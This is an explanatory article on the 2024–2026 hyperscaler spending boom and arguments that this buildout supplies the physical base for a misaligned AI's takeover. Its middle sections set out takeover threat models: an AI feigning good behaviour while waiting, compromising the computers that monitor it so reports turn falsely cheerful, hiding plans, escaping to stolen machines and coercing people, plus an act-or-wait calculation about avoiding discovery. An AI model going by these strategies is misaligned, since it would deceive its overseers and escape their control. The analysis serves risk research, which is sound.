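# The AI infrastructure boom of 2024–2026 and the physical base for an AI takeover

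## What is the argument that people are building what a hostile AI would need?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world against people's will. Most writers on the subject worry about misaligned AI, whose goals differ from what its makers and users intend. Journalists often call such a system "rogue". Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) used the word for AI that acts outside human control or pursues goals people did not intend. Such a system could act against people without hating them if they stood in the way of its goals.

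AI systems run on chips in data centers, and people build, power, guard and repair these facilities. An AI's physical base is the computers, electricity, machines and supply chains it would need to keep running and to act in the world without people. While people operate that base, they have leverage over the AI because they could cut the power or stop replacing servers that fail. The intervention window is the period in which people could still notice a misaligned AI and stop it because it physically depends on them. Even then, stopping it might be difficult, since, as Axios pointed out, there is no single plug to pull when the strongest systems run across many computers at once.

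Since 2024, technology companies have put enormous sums into data centers and the power plants that feed them, and smaller sums into humanoid robots, which are shaped to work in places designed for people. The companies do this to make money. An argument for staying calm led to a dispute over whether they are also shortening the intervention window, and whether anyone would notice if they were.

### Lee's case that a takeover would be slow

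In May 2023, the AI journalist Timothy B. Lee published *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* in Understanding AI. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, had just left Google to warn that machines smarter than people might seize power from them. Lee found it "entirely plausible" that AI systems would learn to improve their own code and would reach or pass human ability at mental work, but he doubted that this would give them power. He argued that controlling the world takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them.

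Lee's main example was the atomic bomb. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard saw that nuclear fission could produce a new kind of weapon, but he could not build one alone. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt and got Albert Einstein to sign it. The project that followed employed tens of thousands of people over six years, and at the end President Truman, not Szilard, decided how to use the bombs. Lee argued that an AI with an idea for a superweapon would likewise need help and would struggle to keep control of what its helpers made. Lee did not think clever persuasion would solve this. An AI might trick a few gullible people out of money, but to build a superweapon it would need co-conspirators who worked for months or years and kept the secret from their own families.

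Lee then considered the scenario in which an AI kills everyone with an engineered virus. The virus would also kill the people who keep the data centers running. If everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, he wrote, the internet would soon stop working, and so would the AI. Robots could not take over, because most of those in use in 2023 did one job in one factory, and few if any could repair an overhead power line or replace a dead server. They also broke down, and people had to repair them. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has likewise argued that an AI that gets its electricity from power plants run by humans would destroy itself by killing all humans.

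Lee concluded that robots might do a large share of physical work in a few decades, and that a takeover might then become more plausible. But the change would be "a gradual, multi-decade process", and people would have plenty of time to change course if they disliked where it was going.

In the comments under the essay on Understanding AI, Lee argued that people would notice a hostile AI trying to arm itself. He was answering Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, whose 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* claimed that a large population of AIs could build enough military equipment to overpower civilization. Lee replied that even an AI with a trillion dollars and the virtual equivalent of a million workers could not just open a killer-robot factory. Large factories need permits, and local officials would want to meet the CEO. The workers would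 figure out what they were building, and some would report it. A factory on a remote island would first need a port and an airport, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Small hidden workshops could make small arms, he wrote, but not the heavy equipment of a global war.

All of this depends, as Lee himself said, on people staying in control of physical assets, and much of his essay is advice on how to do that. He advised operators to protect power plants and factories from hackers and to run safety-critical systems on networks with no internet connection, with human workers on site. He wanted armed forces to keep human operators in charge of drones. He also urged caution about self-driving cars and humanoid robots, since a misaligned AI might use them, and was willing to consider limiting the number of self-driving cars on the road. One reader objected that following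 this advice would mean giving up a lot of productivity. Another, who favored banning robots with human-level dexterity, admitted that there would be strong economic incentives to break the ban. The boom of 2024–2026 tests Lee's advice because those incentives are now at work.

### The buildout argument in four steps

People who make the buildout argument can grant Lee nearly everything he wrote about what an AI lacks. They disagree with him about who will supply it. The argument has four steps:

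1. An AI that wanted to do without people would need a physical base.
2. People will build that base themselves, for commercial and military reasons.
3. AI will come to operate enough of it.
4. A misaligned AI therefore need not order, steal or disguise anything. It can behave well while the work goes on, and the long construction period produces no warning.

The pieces come from several writers, and they do not all fit together neatly.

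Lee also accepts step 1, the need for a physical base. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, made it more precise in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. She defined "self-sufficient" AI as AI systems, together with their infrastructure, that could go on copying themselves if every human died. But step 1 applies only to an AI that wants to do without people, and a takeover might not require that. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could hold firm control of the world while still relying on humans for key physical tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in the online questions and answers that supplement their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* suggests that a superintelligent AI, one far beyond human ability, might need no robots at all, only a couple of assistants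 with access to a biology lab. They don't expect it to need people for long, either. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from the same supplement, says human help with building a power plant would only slow a superintelligence down. If they are right, Lee's window is narrow for reasons unrelated to the boom, and refuting the buildout argument would not widen it.

Karnofsky's Cold Takes post contains the earliest of these statements of step 2. By default, he expected humans to do most of the work of making AI systems numerous and powerful, "because doing so is profitable". His simplified example assumed that training the first AI able to do a remote worker's job takes 10^30 computing operations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. So the company that trained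 the system could run several hundred million copies for a year each on computing power it had already assembled for business reasons. The inputs are rough, but the calculation shows why he thought an AI would not have to find its own first computers.

Others extend step 2 from computers to industry. The research group Forethought, in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), expects "huge" incentives to build factories in which robots make more robots, because cheap physical labor could relieve hunger and disease, and rival states would compete for the weapons it made possible. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the longer AI takes to become smart, the more robots will be ready for it. Lee had counted slowness as a safeguard, but on their view part of the delay would help a hostile AI. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Cotra, Lee conceded that building more chip factories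 would be profitable and that people will push to automate the tasks that hold up chip production. He was less sure that replacing the workers would speed the factories up much.

Step 3 concerns who operates the machines, and the evidence for it is mostly prediction. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) describes a temptation to give AIs more control for economic or military advantage, one that "may be hard to resist". Cotra expects AI companies, chip factories and chip-equipment makers to race to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine companies putting AIs in charge of robot fleets "while congratulating themselves on their boldness". Karnofsky thought AIs would come to take part in high-level company decisions and perhaps operate cars, robots and military aircraft, but he added that the danger did not strictly depend on this. The step also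 depends on how much control counts as "enough". Scheduling deliveries for a power plant does not give an AI control of the plant, and Forethought acknowledges that people may choose never to automate physical work completely.

The fullest early statement of step 4 came in June 2023, a month after Lee's essay, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel asked the researcher Carl Shulman how a takeover might happen, and Shulman described several violent routes and then a quiet one. If the AI "just waits", humans keep building chip factories, computers and robots, partly because rival powers are afraid of falling behind. The takeover can then consist of a government giving its largely automated military an order and the military not obeying. Governments would have openly built the army the AI needed, so it would not have to trick anyone into building a secret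 one.

However, Shulman's version depends on a large assumption, that by the time construction starts, the AIs have already broken into the computers that train and monitor them. The reports that reach people are therefore cheerful and false. Waiting is safe for the AIs only because of that break-in, which someone might have caught. He also said an AI might not wait, because a newer generation of AIs could replace it or someone could uncover it during the delay.

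The other authors stop short of step 4. Karnofsky's AIs also bide their time and mostly behave, but he saw that people could attack or shut down the few places that house most servers. His AIs therefore need a "headquarters" of their own, which they get by recruiting human allies, renting property through them or faking what happens on a company's machines. Step 4 is supposed to make such acts unnecessary. Yudkowsky and Soares come close in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, where they write that an AI could "piggyback on human infrastructure" and use industrial machines "that we've already helpfully built" until it became self-sufficient. But in that passage the AI still has to take control of the machines, even though it doesn't have to build them. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario AI 2027,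 describes another variant, in which superintelligent systems themselves pour resources into robotics and car factories switch to making robots, much as civilian factories switched to military goods in wartime. People would notice construction on that scale, so if it didn't alarm them, that would be because they wanted the robots too.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

Two different conclusions can come out of these steps, and writers slide easily from one to the other. The weak conclusion is that construction gives no signal of intent. A little probability makes this exact. An observation should change the odds that an AI is misaligned only by the following factor:

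new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if the AI is misaligned ÷ chance of it if the AI is not)

For the clandestine robot factory in Lee's comment, the factor is very large, because hardly anyone with honest purposes builds such a thing. For a data center that a company would have built in either case, it is close to one, so the odds barely change. This reasoning needs little more than step 2, that people build for reasons of their own. It seems right about the existence of a facility but may fail for the details. Karnofsky mentions robots that people unwittingly manufacture with back doors through which AIs could take control. An inspector who found such a back door would have evidence that the factory's existence alone does not provide.

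The strong conclusion is that the window for intervention closes unnoticed, so that by the time anyone has a reason to act, people can no longer stop the AI. This requires much more to be true. Automation has to go far enough that the AI can do without human workers, or at least can count on them to keep working. It also requires that nothing outside the construction sites, such as a safety test or a bungled early attempt, exposes the AI in time. Karnofsky guesses that there would be some warning signs. He compares the situation to revolutions, in which people quickly go from not fighting to fighting once they see a chance of success. Yudkowsky and Soares expect no warning at the decisive moment. In *Can we just pull the plug?* they write that a smarter-than-human AI would by default have a strong incentive to hide its plans until it was too late to respond, and that it would escape before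 its operators knew of a problem. In their account, though, the AI escapes by running on computers that people cannot or will not switch off, such as stolen ones or a rogue state's, rather than by waiting for anyone to finish building. They also argue that people have already dismissed earlier warnings. They say companies saw their models planning to steal their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and found reasons to dismiss each incident, and that it is hard to get a company to turn off its revenue. This part of their case is that people ignore warnings, which could be true even if there were many.

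Even if the weak conclusion is true, AI's falling dependence on human labor could still serve as a warning. Lee's essay did not depend on catching an AI in a hostile act. Anyone can count robots, or ask how many people a power plant still employs, and decide that this dependence has fallen far enough, whatever the AI intends. For the strong conclusion to hold, people would have to fail to track that trend, or see it and carry on because stopping would cost too much. In the 2026 debate with Cotra, Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years below 10 percent, but said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even if they were "not amazing", would be a sign that he was wrong.

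## What would an AI need in order to do without people?

Lee was estimating when AI would become self-sufficient in Cotra's sense, meaning that AI systems could outlast humanity with the machines already in place. Cotra (2026) proposed this milestone in *Self-sufficient AI* because people keep arguing over whether existing systems count as AGI, meaning AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. Her test leaves less room for argument.

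Passing this test would require two kinds of work. The AIs would first have to use robots to repair and eventually replace their power plants, chips and buildings. Then they would have to expand. Cotra supposes they could start by making their own code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Once those savings ran out, robots would have to mine quartz pure enough for semiconductors, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up new buildings and power sources. To keep growing, the AIs would also need substitutes for whatever ran short and some protection against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

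An AI that knew how to do all of this would still fail the test if nobody had given it the machines. If people were still maintaining power plants by hand when they all died, the AIs might not be able to build robots fast enough to save the grid. Cotra calls this dependence on deployment "a feature rather than a bug". She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities existed, and she wants a definition under which people who expect a longer delay have to say so. The dependence on deployment also means that people could postpone AI self-sufficiency without making AI less capable, by keeping some of the physical work for themselves.

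Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not within ten, by early 2036. In a debate with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk, Lee said the earliest he found plausible was twenty years. His median was fifty years, and he saw a 10 or 20 percent chance that it would never happen.

Lee is cautious because he has seen robots work and still spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he visited Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots delivered lunches at George Mason University, and wrote that such machines seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee could not name a missing breakthrough and suspected that the robots had been held back by ordinary problems such as repair costs, the need for human attendants and thin margins. He expects that after the first humanoid prototype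 with all the physical abilities of a person, it will take ten to twenty years before the world has 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable humanoid robots. He does not think anyone is close to building that prototype.

Cotra suspects that today's humanoids lack good brains more than good bodies, though roboticists dispute how good the hands are. If she is right, the robots being built now may already count toward the number an AI would need. Suppose makers build 10,000 usable humanoids this year and double their output every year. If none wear out, the total will reach about 10 million after ten years and pass 100 million in the fourteenth. At that rate, a tenfold disagreement about how many robots an AI needs changes the date it would have enough by only three or four years. The date depends much more on whether today's robots are usable at all and whether output would keep doubling.

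### Six layers

In the debate, Cotra said she was craving a detailed map of AI production showing what people and robots do at each stage. A rough version has six layers. The times below assume that everyone vanishes at once and leaves everything in working order.

| Layer | What failure looks like | How soon it would bite |
|---|---|---|
| Running computers | Chips and network links fail, and large jobs crash | Within the hour for the largest training runs; slowly for copies that run separately |
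| Electricity and cooling | Chips overheat and shut down; the grid trips | Seconds to minutes for cooling; probably days to weeks for the grid |
| Repair | Broken servers stay broken | Months to a few years |
| General physical work | Nothing can carry a part or refuel a generator, and the robots themselves wear out | At the first fault that software cannot fix |
| Chip fabrication | No new chips replace the dead ones | Years |
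| Mining and materials | Factories run out of inputs | Years, except for fuel |

Parts in large computer clusters fail often. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on networking software for AI clusters, cites an estimate for 100,000 chips whose network links each last five years on average. With 100,000 links, one fails roughly every 26 minutes, and a single failure during training can stop the whole job. Copies of a finished model are less vulnerable, because a fault stops only the copies on the affected machines.

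Much of the recovery from faults in graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) requires no physical work. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of records from Delta, a University of Illinois system with 1,168 GPUs. The average machine was available 99.5 percent of the time, or all but seven minutes a day, partly because engineers intervened. Some faults cleared only when someone reset the chip or rebooted the machine, and one memory fault lasted 17 days because no monitoring prompted a reset. An AI could presumably send a reboot command, but the engineers also replaced GPUs that kept failing, which a command cannot do.

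*ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month in its AI systems, and that many of those faults needed repair by the vendor. If the rates apply to whole servers and nobody fixes any, half the servers would have failed after 14 to 34 months. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 AI chips where automation took over much of the recovery from faults. Over five months, the longest run without a failure grew from about 24 hours to 80. But repair time still depended mainly on when the outside firm that serviced the chips could come.

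Cooling failures leave much less time. The Uptime Institute (2023), which studies data center failures, could still say that operators could withstand them for minutes, but AI chips run hotter and closer to their limits. *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* (Wild, 2026) describes simulations by the engineering firm Cundall of data centers that lose mains power. In one case, with no backup power for the cooling equipment and no reserve tank of chilled water, temperatures passed industry limits within seconds. With a big enough tank, a liquid-cooled design stayed within its limits throughout. Designers can therefore get a data center through the first minutes without human intervention.

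People can also cause failures. Carrier Management (2025) reported that in November 2025, staff and contractors at a data center in Aurora, Illinois, broke protocol when they switched its cooling towers to a cold-weather mode. The building overheated, their first attempts to fix it made things worse, and a site that handles trillions of dollars in trades a day was down for ten hours. Industry executives partly blamed a lack of automatic controls. Installing such controls to prevent outages also removes one of the jobs that data centers need people to do.

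The grid is harder to leave unattended, and AI sites make it harder to balance. At a gigawatt site, which draws as much power as Boston, half the load can come and go every few seconds, a micro-grid supplier said in Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026). Someone has to balance supply against demand at all hours, though it may not take many people. NYISO's *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026) describes how 37 employees of New York's grid operator, including two caterers, lived at work for eight weeks in the spring of 2020 to keep its control rooms running. That number excludes the crews at power plants and on power lines. Demand also fell so low that the operators had to keep holding voltage down to prevent spikes, a milder form of a problem that a world without people would have.

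Nobody has tried leaving a national grid untended, and guesses in online debates about how long one would keep running range from a few days to a couple of months. Backup equipment would not add much time. According to Practical Engineering (2022), batteries at most telecom facilities last four to eight hours, which matters for AIs that need to communicate between sites. Many data centers have their own generators, but these stop when the fuel runs out.

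Chips wear out over years. AI Impacts gives GPUs a lifetime of five to seven years. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites a shorter lifetime for the Titan supercomputer, whose 18,688 GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, although later replacements often lasted longer. *GATE* assumes that 30 percent of the world's computing stock wears out each year. At that rate, with no new production, half would be gone in about two years and nearly all of it in ten. Making more chips would take a supply chain with only a few firms at each step, and much of the know-how is in engineers' heads. Raw materials would probably run short last, because the AIs would inherit full warehouses and the world's scrap.

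Every repair on this list needs a machine that can open a rack or climb a pole, and those machines break too. If a robot works T hours between breakdowns and each repair takes r hours of another robot's time, the fleet uses a share r/T of its labor to repair itself. Lee's example was a robot that goes back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. If it worked around the clock and the repair took 17 hours, the share would be about a tenth. Perhaps no business would accept such a robot, but an AI trying to survive could. Lee granted that an AI could manage with robots that broke down weekly if it needed only a thousand of them. But each repair uses up a motor, so the fleet would still need a factory that makes motors.

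### Using people as the hands

An AI might not need robots for all of this if people did the work under its direction. Cotra asked Lee about a weaker milestone, in which a thousand unskilled people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells each one what to do. The AI would supply the expertise that takes a technician years to acquire. Lee agreed that something like this could become possible a decade or more before robots could replace people at a reasonable cost, though he hoped people would not put up with it.

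They disagreed about how many people would be needed. Cotra said she meant thousands of people working alongside millions of robots and filling gaps in the robots' work, as in today's nearly automated factories. Lee thought it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions. A robot may do 99 percent of a job, he argued, but someone has to be there for the remaining 1 percent, and the jobs are scattered among crawl spaces, telephone poles and forests. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. He said he did not know whether the total was in the millions or the hundreds of millions.

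Cotra's guess for the present is also tens of millions. Pandemic planning provides a rough check. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, 2025) estimated that up to about 45 million Americans do work that society needs to function and that they probably cannot do from home. Agriculture and health care account for 28 million of them, which leaves about 17 million in one country, not counting foreign mines and chip factories. An AI could do without many of those 17 million, because they serve needs that data centers do not have. But it could not do without all of the 28 million, because the people it kept would have to eat and see doctors, much as New York's grid operators needed caterers. The estimate supports "tens of millions" for today but gives little indication of how far robots could reduce that number.

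The number matters because it determines how many people would have to cooperate with the AI. An AI that depends on tens of millions of workers needs something like a functioning society, and strikes or sabotage could hurt it. Cotra pointed out that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough. She would like someone to track the number over time.

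### Taking power, surviving and growing

An AI could take power long before it was self-sufficient, perhaps with little more than computers that stay on and enough people who obey it. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* points out that an AI could rule the world without robots by enslaving people.

The "headquarters" that Karnofsky describes in his Cold Takes post belongs to this earlier stage. It is property that AIs control, where they can safely run servers, do research and build robots or weapons. It could be small and underground, or spread over many sites, and it would grow as the AIs earned money and bought more land and computing power. Karnofsky compares it to a small country with enough weapons to make others hesitate to attack, even when everyone can see that the AIs there want autonomy.

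Of the items on the checklist, such a headquarters has running computers and perhaps a few factories. It can buy the rest from people, including electricity and chips. It protects the AIs from a shutdown order, but they still depend on people for supplies, so a government that found it could try cutting those off instead of bombing it. To guard against this, the AIs would have to deter the government or set up more headquarters than anyone could find.

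AIs would need much more to survive after the last person is gone, and more still to grow. In a later 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described three thresholds for any industry. At "adequacy", machines can produce something without people, however slowly. At "parity", removing the AIs would hurt output more than removing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. She wrote that no major industry has reached even adequacy, because output would fall to zero without people. She thinks that if the industry that makes and powers AI reached supremacy, armies would be fully automated too, and AIs that wanted to take over could do so trivially.

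Adequacy alone might not keep an AI population running, because the population also has to replace hardware that wears out. At *GATE*'s rate of loss, keeping a million chips in service takes 300,000 new ones a year. A small factory could be enough for a population that stayed small, but growth would require the whole industrial chain. AIs would bypass the checklist if they designed microscopic or biological machines that could copy themselves from common materials, a route Cotra takes seriously.

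### What could wait until afterwards

An AI could do without people before it had all six layers, as long as it could build each missing layer before the lack of it became fatal. Cooling has to work from the first second, and power within hours or days, so the AI would need both in advance, along with some robots to maintain them. It would have years to start making chips. With no people left to interrupt it, it could rebuild industry slowly, starting with a few servers on solar panels, which last for decades, and robots that scavenge GPUs from abandoned homes and data centers.

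So what the AI needs at the moment of acting is confidence that it could fill the gaps later. How much confidence depends on what waiting would cost. Suppose it cares only about surviving in the long run. Acting now is the better bet if

chance of rebuilding if it acts now > chance that nobody stops or replaces it while it waits × chance of rebuilding after the wait

To use invented numbers, an AI might estimate that it had a 60 percent chance of rebuilding if it acted today and a 95 percent chance if it acted in five years. If it also saw only a 50 percent chance of lasting those five years undisturbed, waiting would reduce its overall chance to 47.5 percent, so it would act now, even with half the checklist missing. It would wait if it was confident that it wouldn't be discovered.

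AI Impacts argues that an AI would have difficulty gaining such confidence. If it had never run a chip factory or a power grid, it would be risking its future on untested skills. Robots with perfect hands would not be enough, since people with good hands still have to learn each trade. The AI could practice first, but people would notice it practicing chip manufacture much more easily than they could find out whether it was deceiving them about its goals. This objection is strong if the AI has to practice in secret, but much weaker if a chip maker or a power company already uses it to do the work, because it would then practice on the job and the owner would welcome its improvement.

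## How much is being spent, and why?

Step 2 of the buildout argument is that people will build the physical base for their own reasons. Company accounts are a good way to test this, because listed companies must report what they spend and their executives have to justify it to shareholders every quarter. The relevant figure is capital expenditure, or capex, the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Most of the boom's capex comes from four American companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta. Analysts call them hyperscalers because they run very large data centers.

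| Capex, billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, October guidance | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83 | 132 | about 220 | 78.7 |
| Microsoft | 76 | 118 | about 170 | 45.2 |
| Alphabet | 53 | 91 | 195–205 | 51.4 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 135–145 | 34.9 |
| Together | about 250 | about 413 | 720–740 | about 210 |

For 2024 and 2025, the table uses the amounts the companies reported, with Microsoft's quarters regrouped into calendar years. Amazon (2026) reported buying $83.0 billion of property and equipment in 2024 and $131.8 billion in 2025. Meta (2026) reported $72.2 billion for 2025. Alphabet's 2025 spending was at the low end of the $91–93 billion it had forecast that October. The 2026 columns come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a regular count of the four companies' budgets. Fitzgerald also calculated that the four companies spent 84 percent as much in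 the third quarter of 2026 as in all of 2024, which again puts 2024 at about $250 billion.

Spending has nearly tripled in two years, doubling about every 16 months. In the third quarter it was 84 percent higher than a year before. The companies had spent a little over $515 billion by the end of September. To meet their guidance, they must spend roughly another $205–225 billion by the end of December, about as much as in the record third quarter.

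The four companies raised their spending plans from at least $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion in July. The slight fall since then came from Microsoft, which cut its figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering computing capacity. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars that year. Alphabet has already committed to much of its future spending. Its latest filing shows $1.08 trillion of commitments for equipment, leases and energy, some of them running past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

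Analysts do not expect this growth to last. A chart from the fund manager Vanguard, *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, puts spending at about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then at $1.1–1.2 trillion a year until 2030. Such long-range forecasts deserve little trust, since the companies' own plans changed by $80 billion in six months, but they are a reminder that spending need not keep doubling.

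The midpoint of the companies' 2026 spending guidance is $730 billion, or about 2.3 percent of US GDP, which is roughly $32 trillion a year. The percentage shows only the scale of the spending, not how much it adds to US GDP, because the companies also build abroad and import much of their equipment.

### Why the published totals differ

Estimates of hyperscaler spending for 2026 range from under $500 billion to nearly $1 trillion. Much of the difference comes from which companies analysts count. In March, S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) put the year's total at $495 billion, but it left out Meta and used the spending plans of that time, which were lower. The research firm TrendForce counts nine companies: the four American companies, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. According to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, TrendForce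 expects the nine to spend $957 billion in 2026, 106 percent more than in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027. If TrendForce measures spending as the four American companies do, the other five account for roughly a quarter of the 2026 total. Vanguard's chart shows $777 billion for 2026 but does not name the companies included.

Companies also differ in how they count leases. When a company leases a data center or a batch of servers for most of their useful life, accountants treat the deal much like a purchase and call it a finance lease. Microsoft includes finance leases in its headline capex, which was $45.2 billion for the third quarter. 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026) puts its cash spending for that quarter at $39.4 billion. Amazon's $220 billion is a forecast of cash spending. Some reports subtract what Amazon receives from property sales and incentives, which lowers its 2025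 figure from $131.8 billion to $128.3 billion.

Some of the construction never appears as capex. Fitzgerald describes projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost $41 billion, of which Meta has agreed to invest 20 percent. Other investors will put up the remaining $33 billion or so, which won't count as Meta's capex even though Meta will rent the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029 and fill them with its computers.

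Microsoft's annual figures are also easy to misread because its fiscal year begins in July. The company has already reported the first quarter of fiscal 2027. Spending is growing so fast that shifting the year by six months changes the total by tens of billions of dollars.

### What the money buys

Most of the money goes to computers. Alphabet said that about 65 percent of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment and 35 percent to data centers. Microsoft spent about three quarters of the quarter's capex on short-lived assets, mainly processors (陆, 2026, *微软最新财报出炉*). It also added 24 data centers that quarter.

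The companies do not publish a separate figure for power equipment. Alphabet expects the assets in its data center category to last between seven and forty years. Seven years is short for a building, so the category presumably includes electrical and cooling equipment as well as the buildings themselves.

Amazon's total is the hardest to interpret because Amazon is also a retailer. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reported that its $220 billion includes robots, semiconductors and satellites. In the third quarter, its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in spending, or 65 percent. Some of the rest pays for warehouses and the machines inside them. This is the only place in these accounts where robots are a noticeable expense, and Amazon does not say how much it spends on them.

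Spending gives a very rough idea of physical size. S&P Global cites a capital cost of $25–30 billion per gigawatt of data center. At that price, the four companies' entire 2026 budget would pay for 24 to 30 gigawatts. The true amount must be well below that, since Amazon spends a third of its money elsewhere and prices have risen since S&P Global's September 2025 estimate. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, which works out to about 2.25 million a year.

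Higher prices explain part of the rise. In April, *Microsoft, Meta, and Google just announced billions more in AI spending* (Gerut, 2026) reported that Microsoft expected to invest $190 billion "this year" and attributed about $25 billion of that (13 percent) to higher component prices. It is unclear whether Microsoft meant the calendar year, for which its figure is now $170 billion, but its forecast for the following quarter implied a similar share, about $5 billion of just over $40 billion. Meta also cited higher component prices.

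If an eighth of all four companies' 2026 spending reflects higher prices, the same equipment would have cost about $640 billion without them, instead of $730 billion. That would still be 55 percent more than the companies spent in 2025, compared with the 77 percent rise in the headline figures. On that assumption, higher prices account for a little under 30 percent of the increase, and more or better equipment accounts for the rest.

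A self-sufficient AI would need working computers, and these budgets pay for those, along with some of the electricity and cooling they require. The budgets contribute much less to its other needs, such as robots that can repair servers and mines that produce raw materials. Most chip factories belong to other companies, which receive some of this money when the hyperscalers buy their products.

### Why the companies spend it

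The companies say they are spending this much because customers want more computing power than they can supply, and their sales support this explanation. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS sales in the third quarter of 2026 rose 39 percent from a year earlier to $46.0 billion, their fastest growth in nearly five years. Microsoft's Azure cloud service grew 48 percent to $33.2 billion. Google Cloud grew 103 percent to $30.7 billion, and its operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

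Customers have also signed contracts for work that the companies have yet to deliver. This backlog stood at $578 billion for AWS in the third quarter (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*) and at $677 billion for Microsoft's commercial business, 73 percent more than a year before. Google Cloud's was $462 billion in April, and Alphabet expected to turn just over half of it into revenue within two years. The three backlogs total about $1.7 trillion, more than twice what the four companies plan to spend in 2026.

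The value of a backlog depends on whether the customers can pay, and some of the largest are AI companies that themselves need the boom to continue. *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has promised to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. Microsoft's new commercial orders were 12 percent lower in the third quarter than a year earlier, when one very large Azure order had raised the total.

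Still, the shortage of capacity seems real. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts in October, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." In July, S&P Global (2026) reported that Alphabet was renting capacity from other cloud companies because it could not build fast enough, even though renting cost more than running its own. A company that only wanted to impress investors would have little reason to do that.

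Present sales cannot justify all of the spending. AWS, Azure and Google Cloud took in about $110 billion in the third quarter, while their parent companies spent $175 billion on capex. Over twelve months, Amazon spent $42.4 billion more than its operations brought in, and Alphabet and Meta also spent more cash than they earned in the quarter. In March, S&P Global wrote that analysts could not yet connect AI investment to appreciable returns. Cloud sales have grown faster since then, but the companies are betting on years of further growth. Amazon's CEO, Andy Jassy, expects AWS to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028 and to pass a trillion dollars in yearly revenue within five to ten years.

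Falling share prices in the autumn of 2026 suggested that the investment could turn out badly. That would not weaken the buildout argument's account of motives, which requires only that people build because they expect to profit. The data centers would also still exist, even if their owners had overpaid for them.

Executives rarely say outright that they fear their rivals, though some come close. Jassy said that it might be more convenient to spread the investment over 25 years, "but that's not the world that we live in". He argued that Amazon has to invest to remain the leader. Mark Zuckerberg was vaguer in April when an analyst asked what signs would show that Meta was on course to earn a return. He called it "a very technical question" and said that the company was watching whether it was on track to build leading models. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising on its apps,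 so it cannot point to a cloud backlog as the others can. Its spending looks more like an attempt to secure a place in a future market.

Meta is also the company whose stated aims go furthest beyond ordinary business. In its third-quarter results release, Meta (2026) quoted Zuckerberg on "delivering personal superintelligence for everyone". Fitzgerald, who counts how often each company mentions superintelligence, recorded no mentions by Amazon or Google that quarter. Amazon and Google together plan to spend well over half of the four companies' 2026 total, and they explain the spending in terms of customers and market share.

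Government policy has helped speed up construction and lower its cost. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centers, and a tax law passed that month let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they start using it. But companies still need to believe that someone will pay for the computers.

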